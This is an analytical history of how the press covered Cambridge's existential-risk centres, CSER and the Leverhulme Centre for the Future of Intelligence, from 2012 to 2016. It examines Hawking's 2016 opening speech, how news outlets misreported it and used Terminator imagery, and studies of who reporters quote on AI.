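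Four days after the grant began, CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised another round of jobs. One researcher would study how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and whether cost-benefit analysis can handle it. Another would study whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing extreme risks. Price had been saying since 2012 that it was, so the foundation was funding a test of the centre's own rationale.

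There was still little published work. The university's case study for the national research assessment could list only six publications, so it isn't a full record, but just two of them date from 2015 or earlier. Dasgupta co-wrote one and co-edited the other, and both concern sustainability. The earliest work on AI in the list appeared in 2018. Dasgupta had also helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and had urged the Pope to speak about climate change. The university says the workshop's report partly informed the Pope's encyclical on the environment. That may well be the most influential work by anyone connected with CSER in these years, but Dasgupta had been at Cambridge since 1992 and could very probably have done it without CSER.

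### The Leverhulme award

On 3 December 2015 the university announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for CFI, about $15 million at the time and more than five times the Templeton grant. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". Ó hÉigeartaigh had blamed the failure of the ERC bid partly on the subject's lack of an academic tradition, but that lack could help a bid when the funder wanted disruptive thinking.

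Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER with CRASSH and put together a stronger team than CSER had started with. CSER's founders in 2012 were a philosopher, a cosmologist and a software entrepreneur, none of whom did research on AI. CFI's deputy director was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning. Russell and Murray Shanahan, both AI researchers, led the branches at Berkeley and Imperial College, and Bostrom led Oxford's. In the release, Ghahramani said that machines could now come close to human ability at recognising images, translating and driving, so the case no longer depended on what a future machine might do.

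CFI would also study more than superintelligence, including autonomous weapons and other much nearer-term problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, thought the grant's ten-year term was one of the most important things about it, because talented people could then expect to make careers in the field. The ten-year term was a better answer to leplen's worry than anything CSER could offer in March.

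The release overstated CSER's work. It quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that CFI would build on CSER's "pioneering work on the risks posed by high-level AI". CSER had brought people together, but its first postdoctoral researcher had started only three months earlier, and it planned to hire someone for AI policy the following spring.

The university again announced a centre before it had researchers, but unlike in 2012, the money already existed. The university used the word "launches" in the headline of *The future of intelligence* (2015), although Ó hÉigeartaigh expected an executive director to start in October 2016 and the research posts to begin most likely in April 2017, six months after Hawking opened the centre.

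The 2015 announcement was also easier for newsrooms to cover as ordinary news. The 2012 release, "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future", presented reporters with the possibility of human extinction and a proposal. The 2015 release opened with the amount of funding and the funder's name. It still quoted Hawking saying that human-level AI would probably be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", but this allowed for a good outcome.

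Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre* explained who was funding the work, how long it would last and who would lead it before quoting Price. Business Insider's story on the 2012 announcement was one of the sixteen in the LessWrong count, nearly all of which used a film reference. Another report of the award still began with Doctor Who and HAL, and two reports are far too few to compare with the sixteen.

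In the fortnight around the award, the *New Yorker* ran a 12,000-word article on Oxford's Bostrom, a kind of coverage the subject had not received in 2012. He told the university's press office that it was good to see "some more attention" for these issues (Oxford University, *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*).

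## What did Stephen Hawking say at the 2016 opening, and how was it reported?

CFI opened on the evening of 19 October 2016 in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. Hawking gave a speech of about 400 words. Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's deputy director, introduced him, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016). ITPro also listed Huw Price and Margaret Boden as speakers. Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, had worked on artificial intelligence for more than fifty years and sat on CFI's advisory board with Martin Rees.

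On 18 October the University of Cambridge (2016) published an announcement in which Hawking called the rise of powerful AI "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Reporters therefore had the line before he delivered it at the opening. He had made the same point in the *Independent* in 2014, and the university had quoted a version of it when it announced the Leverhulme award.

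### What the centre would do

The university claimed that CFI was the first centre of its kind to examine both the risks and benefits of AI, in both the short and long term. Its executive director was Stephen Cave, a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. In Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre*, he put the core team at about 15 and said he was starting to recruit about 12 postdoctoral researchers, not all of whom would work in Cambridge.

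The University of Cambridge counted seven projects for the first three years. The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* (2016) listed nine, with a line on each. The project on value alignment dealt with the problem of Price's furniture factory. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine-learning researcher, led the project on trust and transparency, which was about making systems that people can inspect and rely on. Another covered the regulation of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Political researchers would study how AI might affect democratic representation and accountability. Others would ask what "general intelligence" means, or whether a machine could be a person.

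Much of this would have been worth doing even if nobody had expected machines to become smarter than us, and Boden's own worries did not depend on that prospect. In the BBC report "Stephen Hawking: Will AI kill or save humankind?", she said she was not worried about our imminent extinction, but about the enthusiasm in Japan for using robots to look after old and sick people, which she feared might be dehumanising. "I'm scared of that," she said. She did not expect robots to replace people in work that takes empathy. The BBC's reporter added that AI could soon let governments cut the growing cost of social care, at the expense of the people who need it.

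### The speech, in order

In *LCFI Launch*, the transcript CFI published with a recording, Hawking (2016) began by joking that we spend a great deal of time on history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so he welcomed people studying the future of intelligence instead. He then said that intelligence is central to being human and that everything civilisation has achieved came from it, from mastering fire to understanding the cosmos.

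Hawking then made the speech's only explicit argument. He believed there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can, in theory, match and exceed human intelligence.

Hawking said he believed the premise but didn't defend it. He and his co-authors had made a better case in 2014. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than those in a human brain, which at least gives a sceptic an argument to dispute.

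If brains and computers can achieve the same things, a computer can do whatever we can, but it doesn't follow that it could do more. For that, Hawking also needed to show that human brains fall short of what is possible. Price had argued this in his 2013 essay, citing the limits that biology puts on the brain. The university gave a similar reason in its report of the opening, that machines would be free of limited memory and slow biochemistry. This step is easy to supply, but Hawking left it out. He also said "in theory", which doesn't indicate how long any of this would take.

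Hawking then discussed the pace of research, citing self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go as signs of what was coming. He said that enormous investment was pouring in and that the achievements so far would "surely pale" beside those of the coming decades. In 2014 he and his co-authors had written "probably" rather than "surely". He was extrapolating from a recent trend, and Boden told the BBC that she was less convinced than he was that AI was advancing so quickly.

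Hawking spoke about the benefits of AI before its dangers. He said nobody could predict what we might achieve with our minds "amplified by AI". Perhaps we could undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature, he said, and surely we would aim to end disease and poverty. He concluded that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation.

It could also be the last, he went on, unless we learned to avoid the risks. He named four:

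- powerful autonomous weapons
- new ways for the few to oppress the many
- great disruption to the economy
- an AI that develops "a will of its own", in conflict with ours

Hawking said that AI *will* bring the first three dangers, but only that it *could*, in the future, develop a will that conflicts with ours. The first three could happen without a new kind of machine, if people use AI badly or can't adjust to it. Only the last resembles the concern that brought Price and Tallinn together, and Hawking gave no reason to expect it.

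Hawking's choice of words also made the danger sound more like a film than it had to. A factory controller with a badly chosen goal does not need a will, in the ordinary sense, to do terrible harm. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors had described I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and written that the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. He left both points out of the 2016 speech. Listeners heard about a machine with aims different from ours, but not how it would acquire them. The sentence reappeared in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quoted it from there.

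Hawking then said that, "in short", powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. This was not a summary of what he had just said, which was that AI would bring dangers alongside its benefits. Perhaps he thought that anything much cleverer than us would change so much that a middling result was unlikely, but he never said so. His next sentence, "We do not yet know which", was more modest and gave a better reason for the centre to exist.

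Hawking said this uncertainty was why he and a few others had called in 2014 for more research, and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" The remark was at least partly a joke. The proposal for CFI came out of CSER, where Hawking was an adviser, so the people who listened to him were colleagues who already agreed. It is not known whether his fame helped persuade the Leverhulme Trust.

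Hawking ended by calling the centre's research "crucial to the future of our civilisation and of our species" and wishing everyone luck. He used the same formula a year later at a technology conference in Lisbon. Detrick (2017) reported for *Fortune*, in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, that he said effective AI could be the biggest event in our civilisation's history, "Or the worst. We just don't know."

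### Best, worst or both?

In a rough comparison of 20 news stories about the opening, not counting reprints, 17 included both halves of Hawking's line, one included only the bad half, and two left the line out.

A report by the Indian news agency PTI, published in India's *Tribune* on 20 October, began with Hawking's warning that powerful AI might turn out to be "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" but left out the other half of his sentence, that it might be the best. PTI's writer very probably had the full sentence and cut it, because PTI credited the *Guardian* for some of Hawking's other words, and Business Insider, which took the sentence from the *Guardian*, printed both halves. The writer did add the words "despite its potential benefits" and went on to quote Hawking on some of those benefits.

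The headlines were more one-sided than the articles, and at least five of the twenty gave only the bad news. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* told readers to "run for the hills" in the line below the headline, then quoted him in full and said it was "not all bad news". In Sri Lanka, Ada Derana ran the *Telegraph*'s story as *Stephen Hawking says artificial intelligence could be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016), and Rediff ran PTI's text as *Artificial intelligence may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016). Hawking had not used the word "disaster". Even the BBC, which had used "kill or save" in the headline of its main report, titled a short video page *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*.

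Other headlines included both outcomes. Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking* headline continued with "Either The Best Or The Worst Thing", and Chacksfield's *Stephen Hawking*, for TechRadar, borrowed the best and worst of times from Dickens. VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* is probably the most accurate headline, since he had expressed uncertainty.

Several reporters thought Hawking had changed his mind. Silicon UK wrote that he seemed "to have mellowed", and International Business Times' *Will robots take over* found him far more optimistic than in his "previous doomsday comments". The speech was more optimistic than his remark to the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. But he had already written about incalculable benefits and risks earlier in 2014, in the article the speech borrowed from. The writer Calum Chace noticed this, and his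 *The Hawking Recursion* (2016) described the speech as a repetition of the earlier remarks.

Information Age made the opposite mistake. It said most of the speech was about worst cases, but Hawking spent roughly 90 words on the benefits and 65 on the dangers.

### How the droids got in

Agence France-Presse (AFP) published the phrase that departed furthest from Cambridge's announcement. Guihaire (2016), in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, wrote that CFI would look into applications ranging from smartphones and robot surgeons to "'Terminator' style military droids". Hawking did not suggest these words, because AFP had already used them in *British artificial intelligence hub opens*, an earlier version written before he spoke. CFI had in fact planned a project on whether and how to regulate autonomous weapons.

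The rest of the AFP report was measured. Cave told the agency that AI could enhance people instead of replacing them, and that "we need to be very sure" machines are trustworthy before letting them take important decisions. But the droids were in the report's second sentence, and newspapers elsewhere printed the story unchanged, including Bangladesh's The Daily Star, under the headline *Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*.

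The technology site Inverse then put droids in its headline, *Stephen Hawking Just Opened an A.I. Lab That Will Research Droids*. Brown's article credited AFP for Hawking's words and began with a still from the 2015 film *Terminator Genisys*. By the third paragraph, Brown had explained that CFI would consider how policymakers should regulate intelligent weapons, and had compared this with the voluntary guidelines that standards bodies were writing. VICE News ended with a list much like AFP's, but with "military drones" instead of droids, which is more accurate.

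Other reports made smaller errors, some of them inside quotation marks. Hawking said that *perhaps* AI would help us undo some of the damage of industrialisation. AI Business' *Stephen Hawking* (2016), based on a story in the *Independent*, left out "perhaps", which made the remark sound like a promise. Hawking was expressing hope when he said that we can't predict what our amplified minds might achieve, but ITPro reported this as one of his concerns.

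The worst case was RT's *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking*. The Russian broadcaster's website reported that robots could develop autonomous weapons or new ways to "oppress the many". Hawking never mentioned robots. He had warned that *the few* might oppress the many, meaning that some people would use AI against others. By leaving out "the few", RT made robots the oppressors and lost his point about political power.

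CFI's connection with CSER also caused some confusion. When the award came in 2015, Price and his colleagues announced that CFI would be "a stand-alone centre" that worked closely with CSER. Business Insider described the relationship correctly, but wrote that Jaan Tallinn funded CSER, although by then the Templeton World Charity Foundation was paying for much of its work. The BBC at one point called the new centre the "Centre for the Study of Intelligence", blending the two names. ScienceAlert told readers that the older centre "already offers courses in subjects such as 'Terminator Studies'". No such course existed. The phrase was a tabloid nickname from November 2012 that had been repeated for four years.

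### The same weeks in Westminster and Washington

Hawking spoke in the middle of an unusually busy month for AI policy. On 12 October the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had published its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). In a press release, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the committee complained that the government had no strategy for teaching people the skills they would need. Its interim chair, Tania Mathias, added that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

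The MPs were mostly interested in how systems already in use treat people. They wanted AI to be transparent, accountable and free from bias, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence. They also proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016). People worried about human extinction had also taken part in the inquiry. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for a hearing that May lists joint written evidence from FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project.

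The White House had published its own report the week before the opening. International Business Times contrasted the White House's fears for American jobs with Hawking's "more extreme" expectations. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* mentioned the MPs and the Partnership on AI, a new body through which Google's DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM meant to promote ethical development. RT and The Sociable also mentioned some of these efforts, and Inverse mentioned standards bodies, so at least five of the twenty stories placed the Cambridge centre among other attempts to deal with AI.

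One critic used the Commons report against Hawking. In The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity*, the critic argued that talk of doomsday flatters technology companies, attracts generous funding, and distracts people from real dangers such as permanent unemployment. The article also said that the programs that had beaten people at Go were refinements of methods from the 1980s, and had improved because of more data and computing power.

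The point about Go is a fair warning against reading too much into one victory, but gains from data and computing power are still gains, and Hawking had mentioned the investment that was paying for them. In the critic's main example, an AI guarding America's nuclear missiles during the Cold War mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion, and launches. The critic meant to show that the fault would lie with human incompetence, not an evil machine. Price would have agreed, since he had said from 2012 onwards that the danger needs no malice. But the AI in the story still brings about the end of humanity, which makes it a rather good example of the risk that the critic calls fanciful.

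The criticism also fit CFI poorly. The critic preferred the Commons report because it concentrated on economic, social and ethical concerns, but several of CFI's first projects, such as those on transparency and democracy, addressed the same concerns.

### Counting the Terminators again

In 2012 a LessWrong commenter found the Terminator's picture in 8 of 16 stories about CSER and its name in the text of 11. The same count for the twenty stories about CFI gives very different figures:

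- 1 of the 20, the Inverse story, had a picture from the Terminator films.
- 6 of the 20 mentioned the Terminator in the text, including Inverse.
- 14 of the 20 had neither.

Six of the 20 stories in 2016 used the Terminator in some form, compared with at least 12 of 16 in 2012. Fourteen used neither the Terminator nor HAL, up from one in 2012, though VICE News compared AI with *Westworld*, a television series about killer robots in an amusement park.

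The six outlets used the film in different ways. Only Information Age treated it as a possible future, writing that "a Terminator-like scenario is not inconceivable" and describing an arms race that ends with the machines wiping us out. AFP and Inverse mentioned it in connection with military droids, and ScienceAlert in connection with its imaginary course. ShortList complained that Hawking had done little to dispel such images. The BBC mentioned it only to dismiss it, calling the care of old people "rather more urgent than the threat from some future Terminator".

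Five outlets covered both CSER in 2012 and CFI, and comparing their coverage of the two centres avoids some of the problems of comparing different sets of publications.

| Outlet | November 2012 | October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Terminator picture above a "robot uprising" | BBC dismissed "some future Terminator" |
| ITPro | Millman's story promised to see off a "Terminator-style threat" | ITPro used no film |
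| Silicon UK | "Robot Apocalypse" in the headline | Silicon UK used no film |
| TechRadar | "Robot apocalypse" in the headline, with a line from HAL | Chacksfield used no film |
| Business Insider | Film reference of some kind | Business Insider used no film |

All five had become more sober. The BBC's change is the most telling, because so many other sites had rewritten its 2012 story.

The count of twenty has its own weaknesses. It includes nothing from the *Daily Mail* or the *Sun*, the papers most likely to have coined "Terminator studies", and they may well have gone on as before. It also omits the original reports in the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, though other writers in the sample relied on both. It includes a few specialist sites where nobody would expect a killer robot, such as AI Business and The Long and Short, whose magazine article *Every aspect of our lives will be transformed*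 (2016) printed the whole speech. The stories are also no more independent than those of 2012. Adding the three reprints, two of AFP's story and one of PTI's, gives 8 mentions in 23 stories.

The biggest difficulty is that some of the stories, including PTI's and RT's, survive only as text, so more than one may have carried a Terminator picture. But for the 2016 share to match that of 2012, at least nine of the fourteen stories without a Terminator would need to have originally had a picture of one. Two of those fourteen, in Silicon UK and International Business Times, used a photograph of Hawking.

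The change may also have been recent. Chace, writing in the week of the opening, recalled that after Hawking's first warnings the papers had been "full of pictures of the Terminator" for about a year, which he called "the Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015". He disliked the pictures because they made sensible AI researchers cringe, which led some to play down the risks and others, including senior people at Google, to stop talking about them. If Chace remembered correctly, newspapers were still regularly using Terminator pictures three years after Cambridge first publicly took up the subject.

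## Did the Cambridge name change how AI risk was covered?

Cambridge's name could have led journalists to write more about AI risk, joke about it less, quote different people, or credit different people with the ideas. The most direct evidence is about credit, because in November 2012 one journalist compared Cambridge with the Singularity Institute in an article and said which he thought was better.

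### The *Sunday Times* article

Bryan Appleyard talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky for *The Sunday Times* and found him "simplistic in his understanding of moral norms", according to *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite*, a blog post by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, that quotes the article and objects to it. Yudkowsky had told Appleyard "You would not kill a baby", which Appleyard took as an example of a rule that a programmer could easily give a machine. Appleyard replied that SS officers had killed babies once Nazism had changed the society around them. He thought machines would end up much further from human norms than that, however we programmed them.

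Appleyard thought the Cambridge group had "a much more sophisticated grasp of these issues". He quoted Huw Price as saying that humans seem to occupy "some tiny corner" of the space of possible intelligence, and that something could be intelligent without having a mind at all like ours.

Yudkowsky had published this idea four years earlier, in a 2008 paper that he wrote in 2005. He asked readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map contains other kinds of mind. He concluded that we shouldn't expect a machine to think as we do. Price's version also uses the image of a corner.

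MIRI also thought Appleyard had its view of morality backwards. The institute had argued that nobody could make a machine safe by programming in moral rules, because human values are too complicated to write down, so the machine would probably have to learn them by studying people. Even that might not be enough, because people's values change, and an AI that had learned the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Appleyard had made a very similar point about the SS, and thought Yudkowsky had missed it.

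Price may well have got the idea from Yudkowsky through Jaan Tallinn, and he didn't claim it as his own in the lines Appleyard quoted. But the University of Cambridge had traced the worry about AI back to I. J. Good, who had trained there, so a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that the whole line of thought came from Cambridge.

This is one article by one journalist, and MIRI, the injured party, chose which passages to quote. Appleyard denied making a mistake when the post's writer told him about it. He had spoken to Yudkowsky and may have formed his opinion from the whole conversation. Journalists also misread MIRI when they had no professor to compare it with. A Franco-German documentary had called its members naive for believing in "the good in robots", when they had been saying for a decade that AI would be harmful by default. The science writer Carl Zimmer described their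 views correctly in *Playboy*. Appleyard may have trusted Price because of Price's Cambridge chair, or he may just have misunderstood Yudkowsky.

In the LessWrong discussion *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, one commenter recalled the economist Robin Hanson's argument that well-known academics avoid risky subjects until they become fashionable, then take them over from the people who started them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he would welcome fashion if it reduced existential risk. That is a good answer if credit is only a matter of pride, but a weaker one if readers who have been told that Yudkowsky is simplistic never look up the paper where he worked the idea out.

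Price's essay in the *New York Times* two months later is better evidence that a Cambridge professor could get a hearing. The person who shared it on LessWrong, in *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, found nothing in it new to the forum's readers, but was pleased to see the subject getting mainstream attention. Another reader called it one of the only mainstream articles to explain that an AI could be dangerous without malice, and praised Price for leaving out the Terminator. The argument did less well with the newspaper's own readers. LessWrong users complained that the most popular comments under the essay missed the point.

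### Oxford had a famous name too

According to the LessWrong post that reported 119 sources on Google News, CSER drew more attention in two days, before it had any employees, than FHI or the Singularity Institute usually got. The post gave no figures for the other two. FHI had by then been working on existential risk for seven years.

The Cambridge name alone probably does not explain the coverage. The Future of Humanity Institute had Oxford's name, which is at least as famous, but newspapers did not give it the same attention. The Cambridge project also got little notice in the spring, when it already had the same university and founders.

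CSER's launch was also easier to report than FHI's seventh year of seminars. Comparing CSER's announcement with FHI's opening in 2005 would be fairer, but nobody seems to have counted the articles about FHI's opening.

The closest thing to a count for the British press is in Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023). In June 2023 she searched the news database Nexis for articles mentioning both "existential risk" and AI, and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The earliest British one, from 2007, was about a BBC television series on which FHI's Nick Bostrom was a guest. Her account then jumps to 2012, when she thinks CSER put existential risk "on the media map". She writes that the centre and Martin Rees dominated the British discussion for some time afterwards.

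This supports the view that Cambridge increased the amount of coverage, at least in Britain. But the phrase Nerlich searched for is in the centre's name, so any article that named CSER and mentioned AI would turn up, while an article about Yudkowsky's fear that AI will kill everyone would turn up only if its writer used the phrase. She also worked through the 200 articles by picking out the main events and people, so we don't know how many came from 2012. In English-language news as a whole, she saw a real upturn only from around 2017, five years after the announcement.

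Some of the attention probably went to Oxford. In June 2013, *The Men Trying To Save Us From the Machines*, a Slashdot post by nk497, described Tallinn as having teamed up with "Oxbridge researchers" and named FHI before CSER. In 2015 the *New Yorker* published 12,000 words about Bostrom. The publicity may therefore have helped the subject more than it helped Cambridge, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped.

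### The same name in 2012 and 2016

Reporters used the Cambridge name in opposite ways in 2012. Hui opened with a question about science fiction, then reported that people at Cambridge thought it deserved serious study. Legge's article in the *Independent* was headlined "Will machines kill mankind? Cambridge academics want to know". In both stories, the university's name gave readers a reason to take a strange question seriously. The *Daily Mail* used the name in a joke about an old university and a killer robot. io9's *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence* reported that Price wanted to push the risks "forward in the respectable scientific community", but its writer was waiting to see whether anyone would take him seriously.

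At least 12 of the 16 stories from 2012 used the Terminator joke, against 6 of the 20 about CFI's opening in 2016. Both samples are rough, but the drop is large. All 36 stories were about a Cambridge centre, so the Cambridge name alone can't explain why the coverage changed.

Coverage of AI risk doesn't seem to have become steadily calmer after 2012. We would expect it to have done so if reputation were the main cause, even if, as Price could reply, a reputation takes years to have an effect. Calum Chace remembered a year full of Terminator pictures after Stephen Hawking's first warnings in 2014. Price (2023) was still replying to an article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and traced the idea to "the fringes of tech culture". A few years earlier, a *New Scientist* editorial that CSER quoted on its website said that the subject "even has its own centre at the University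 of Cambridge". The writer meant this as a sign that people should take the subject seriously, though "even" suggests that the centre still came as a surprise.

### What else changed

From 2013, newspapers mostly followed Hawking wherever he spoke and took little interest without him, as we would expect if his fame drove the coverage. Headlines attributed a speech by Rees to him, and his 2014 remark to the BBC was a bigger story than anything CSER did that year. But the announcement of November 2012 was reported around the world without him. His fame doesn't explain the calmer tone either, since his own warnings had set off the year of Terminator pictures.

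An organised publicity campaign should produce a burst of stories with none before or after. That fits the timing very well, because the stories came in a rush in November 2012 and the press ignored most of what CSER did in 2014. A campaign doesn't explain why reporters behaved differently in 2016, when the university also had a publicity plan. But by then the university had money and projects to announce instead of a proposal about extinction, which probably affected the tone more than the Cambridge name did.

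If the events of 2014 and 2015 caused the change, it should start in the second half of 2014, and the stories should name Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the "buzzing" in the media to these same three. Nerlich found that Musk's name appeared more often in the British press from 2015, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom. So Cambridge still featured in the coverage through Rees, but was no longer its main focus.

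If progress in AI explains the change, we should see more coverage of AI in general, both hopeful and fearful, including in stories unrelated to Cambridge. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, seven months before CFI opened. By then, reporters could cite a real program as an example of impressive AI, as Hawking did in his speech, so they may have had less need to refer to films.

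These explanations overlap, and two small samples taken four years apart can't separate them. Musk and Hawking spoke while AI was visibly improving, and the Leverhulme Trust made its grant in the same period.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016) used much more data in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and pulled out the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI on a five-point scale, and mark any specific hopes or fears, including the fear of losing control of AI.

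The share of articles that discussed AI rose sharply from late 2009, three years before Cambridge's announcement. By 2016 it was more than four times as high as in 2009, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, HackerNoon's summary of the research. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

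Fast and Horvitz called the cause of the rise "unclear" but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI. It also followed a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had discussed whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he may have been more likely to mention it. Still, the *New York Times* was reporting this fear in 2009, citing AI researchers and without help from Cambridge.

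The figures for fear of losing control of AI rest on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. The researchers counted a fear if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Their example of losing control was Skynet, so a joke about the Terminator could probably count along with a serious warning. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program trained on the newspaper's paragraphs, which makes it less likely that the trend reflected only one newspaper's choices.

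### Whom reporters quote

In November 2012 a philosopher did most of the talking about AI, which was unusual. In the 2018 study of the British press that Nielsen described, far more sources came from industry than from universities.

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI specialists at universities in each country, up to September 2019. In Britain, the ten most mentioned people received 77 per cent of all mentions, and 92 of the 150 received none. Academics with more citations were not measurably more likely to be mentioned, but those who worked with companies were mentioned far more often. The 20 British academics with industry ties received 57 per cent of the mentions but only 15 per cent of the citations.

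Brennen and colleagues were careful about the cause, since companies have big press offices but also hire academics who are already well known. Reporters told them that they go back to people who give good quotes, and a tabloid journalist admitted to reworking quotations from other outlets in a way that came close to stealing. Price's remarks had spread through this kind of reuse in 2012, which means the first few reporters to write about a subject can decide who gets quoted in later coverage.

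The study can't show how much Cambridge's name affected coverage, because the researchers didn't compare universities. They also sampled only academics who listed AI as their field, which excluded most of the people discussed here, including the physicists Rees and Hawking.

More recent studies of the American press also find that most quotes come from companies. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles from the first three months of 2024 worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to treat people from outside the industry as sceptics, and one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from one year in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*.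 The tone was generally cautious, but it was more positive when the only sources were developers or vendors talking about their own tools, so the choice of sources does seem to affect the tone. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a study of the *Times* and the *Journal*, also examined quoted sources, but it focused on AI's effects on society in general and found that articles about social and economic impact were the most common.

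None of these studies isolates the effect of the Cambridge name. They compare years, kinds of source and the ties of individual academics, but not stories that mentioned Cambridge with similar stories that didn't.

### Prestige without expertise

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, thought that prestige had misled people. The paper is a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018, many of them by "expanding experts", Galanos's term for people who were undoubtedly expert in something else. Galanos followed their statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos gave Hawking and Musk as examples of people who popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI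 programming.

The chronology starts more than a year after CSER's announcement, but the complaint applies to CSER too, since none of its founders did research on AI. Three days after Price's essay came out in the *New York Times*, Dechter (2013), who had spent many months trying to create an AI algorithm, replied in a blog post, *Is AI scary?*, that he was "not remotely worried". A reader who knew nothing about AI would have heard from Price, a philosopher, but not from Dechter.

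People who build AI learn how hard it is to make progress, which is a good reason to listen to Dechter about how soon a very capable machine might arrive. But that experience is little help in judging whether such a machine would be safe, because nobody in 2013 had any experience with one.

AI researchers were also more involved than the objection suggests. Some had met at Asilomar in 2009, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking. In January 2015 the *Guardian* quoted Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an AI expert then at Oxford, who said that "dumb-smart" programs could become an existential risk if people used them at scale. He pointed out that viruses such as Ebola do terrible harm without thinking. Nerlich considered him a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist debate, but Shadbolt's point is almost the same as Price's warning about "dumb optimizers" two years earlier.

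Surveys of the field also suggest that outsiders weren't the only people worried. The World Economic Forum reported that the most cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs this century, though they found it very hard to say when. *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a Slashdot post by DaveS7, repeated a report that 18 per cent of 170 experts believed superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. The survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, had actually asked for probabilities, and 18 per cent was the average answer. That average is far too high to dismiss the worry as a mistake made by physicists, though it doesn't show a consensus that disaster is coming.

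The objection is mostly right about the newspapers. They printed famous people's opinions on a subject those people hadn't studied, and a title such as Astronomer Royal could easily make a guess look like a finding, though the guess wasn't necessarily wrong. But the objection doesn't account for everyone the newspapers passed over. Yudkowsky had no university post, but he had worked on AI risk for longer than anyone at Cambridge, and Appleyard preferred Price to him as well.

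### Warnings from the companies

In May 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023). By 2026 the heads of AI laboratories and their staff were giving such warnings, and reporters no longer needed a Cambridge professor to make the idea respectable. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), which covered 6,006 articles from the first half of the year, treated the influence of chief executives on public opinion as a separate topic. Readers who could dismiss Price in 2012 for never having built an AI can now dismiss chief executives for having a commercial interest in it. A university centre might seem more independent, although many of the academics whom reporters quote about AI also have ties to the companies.
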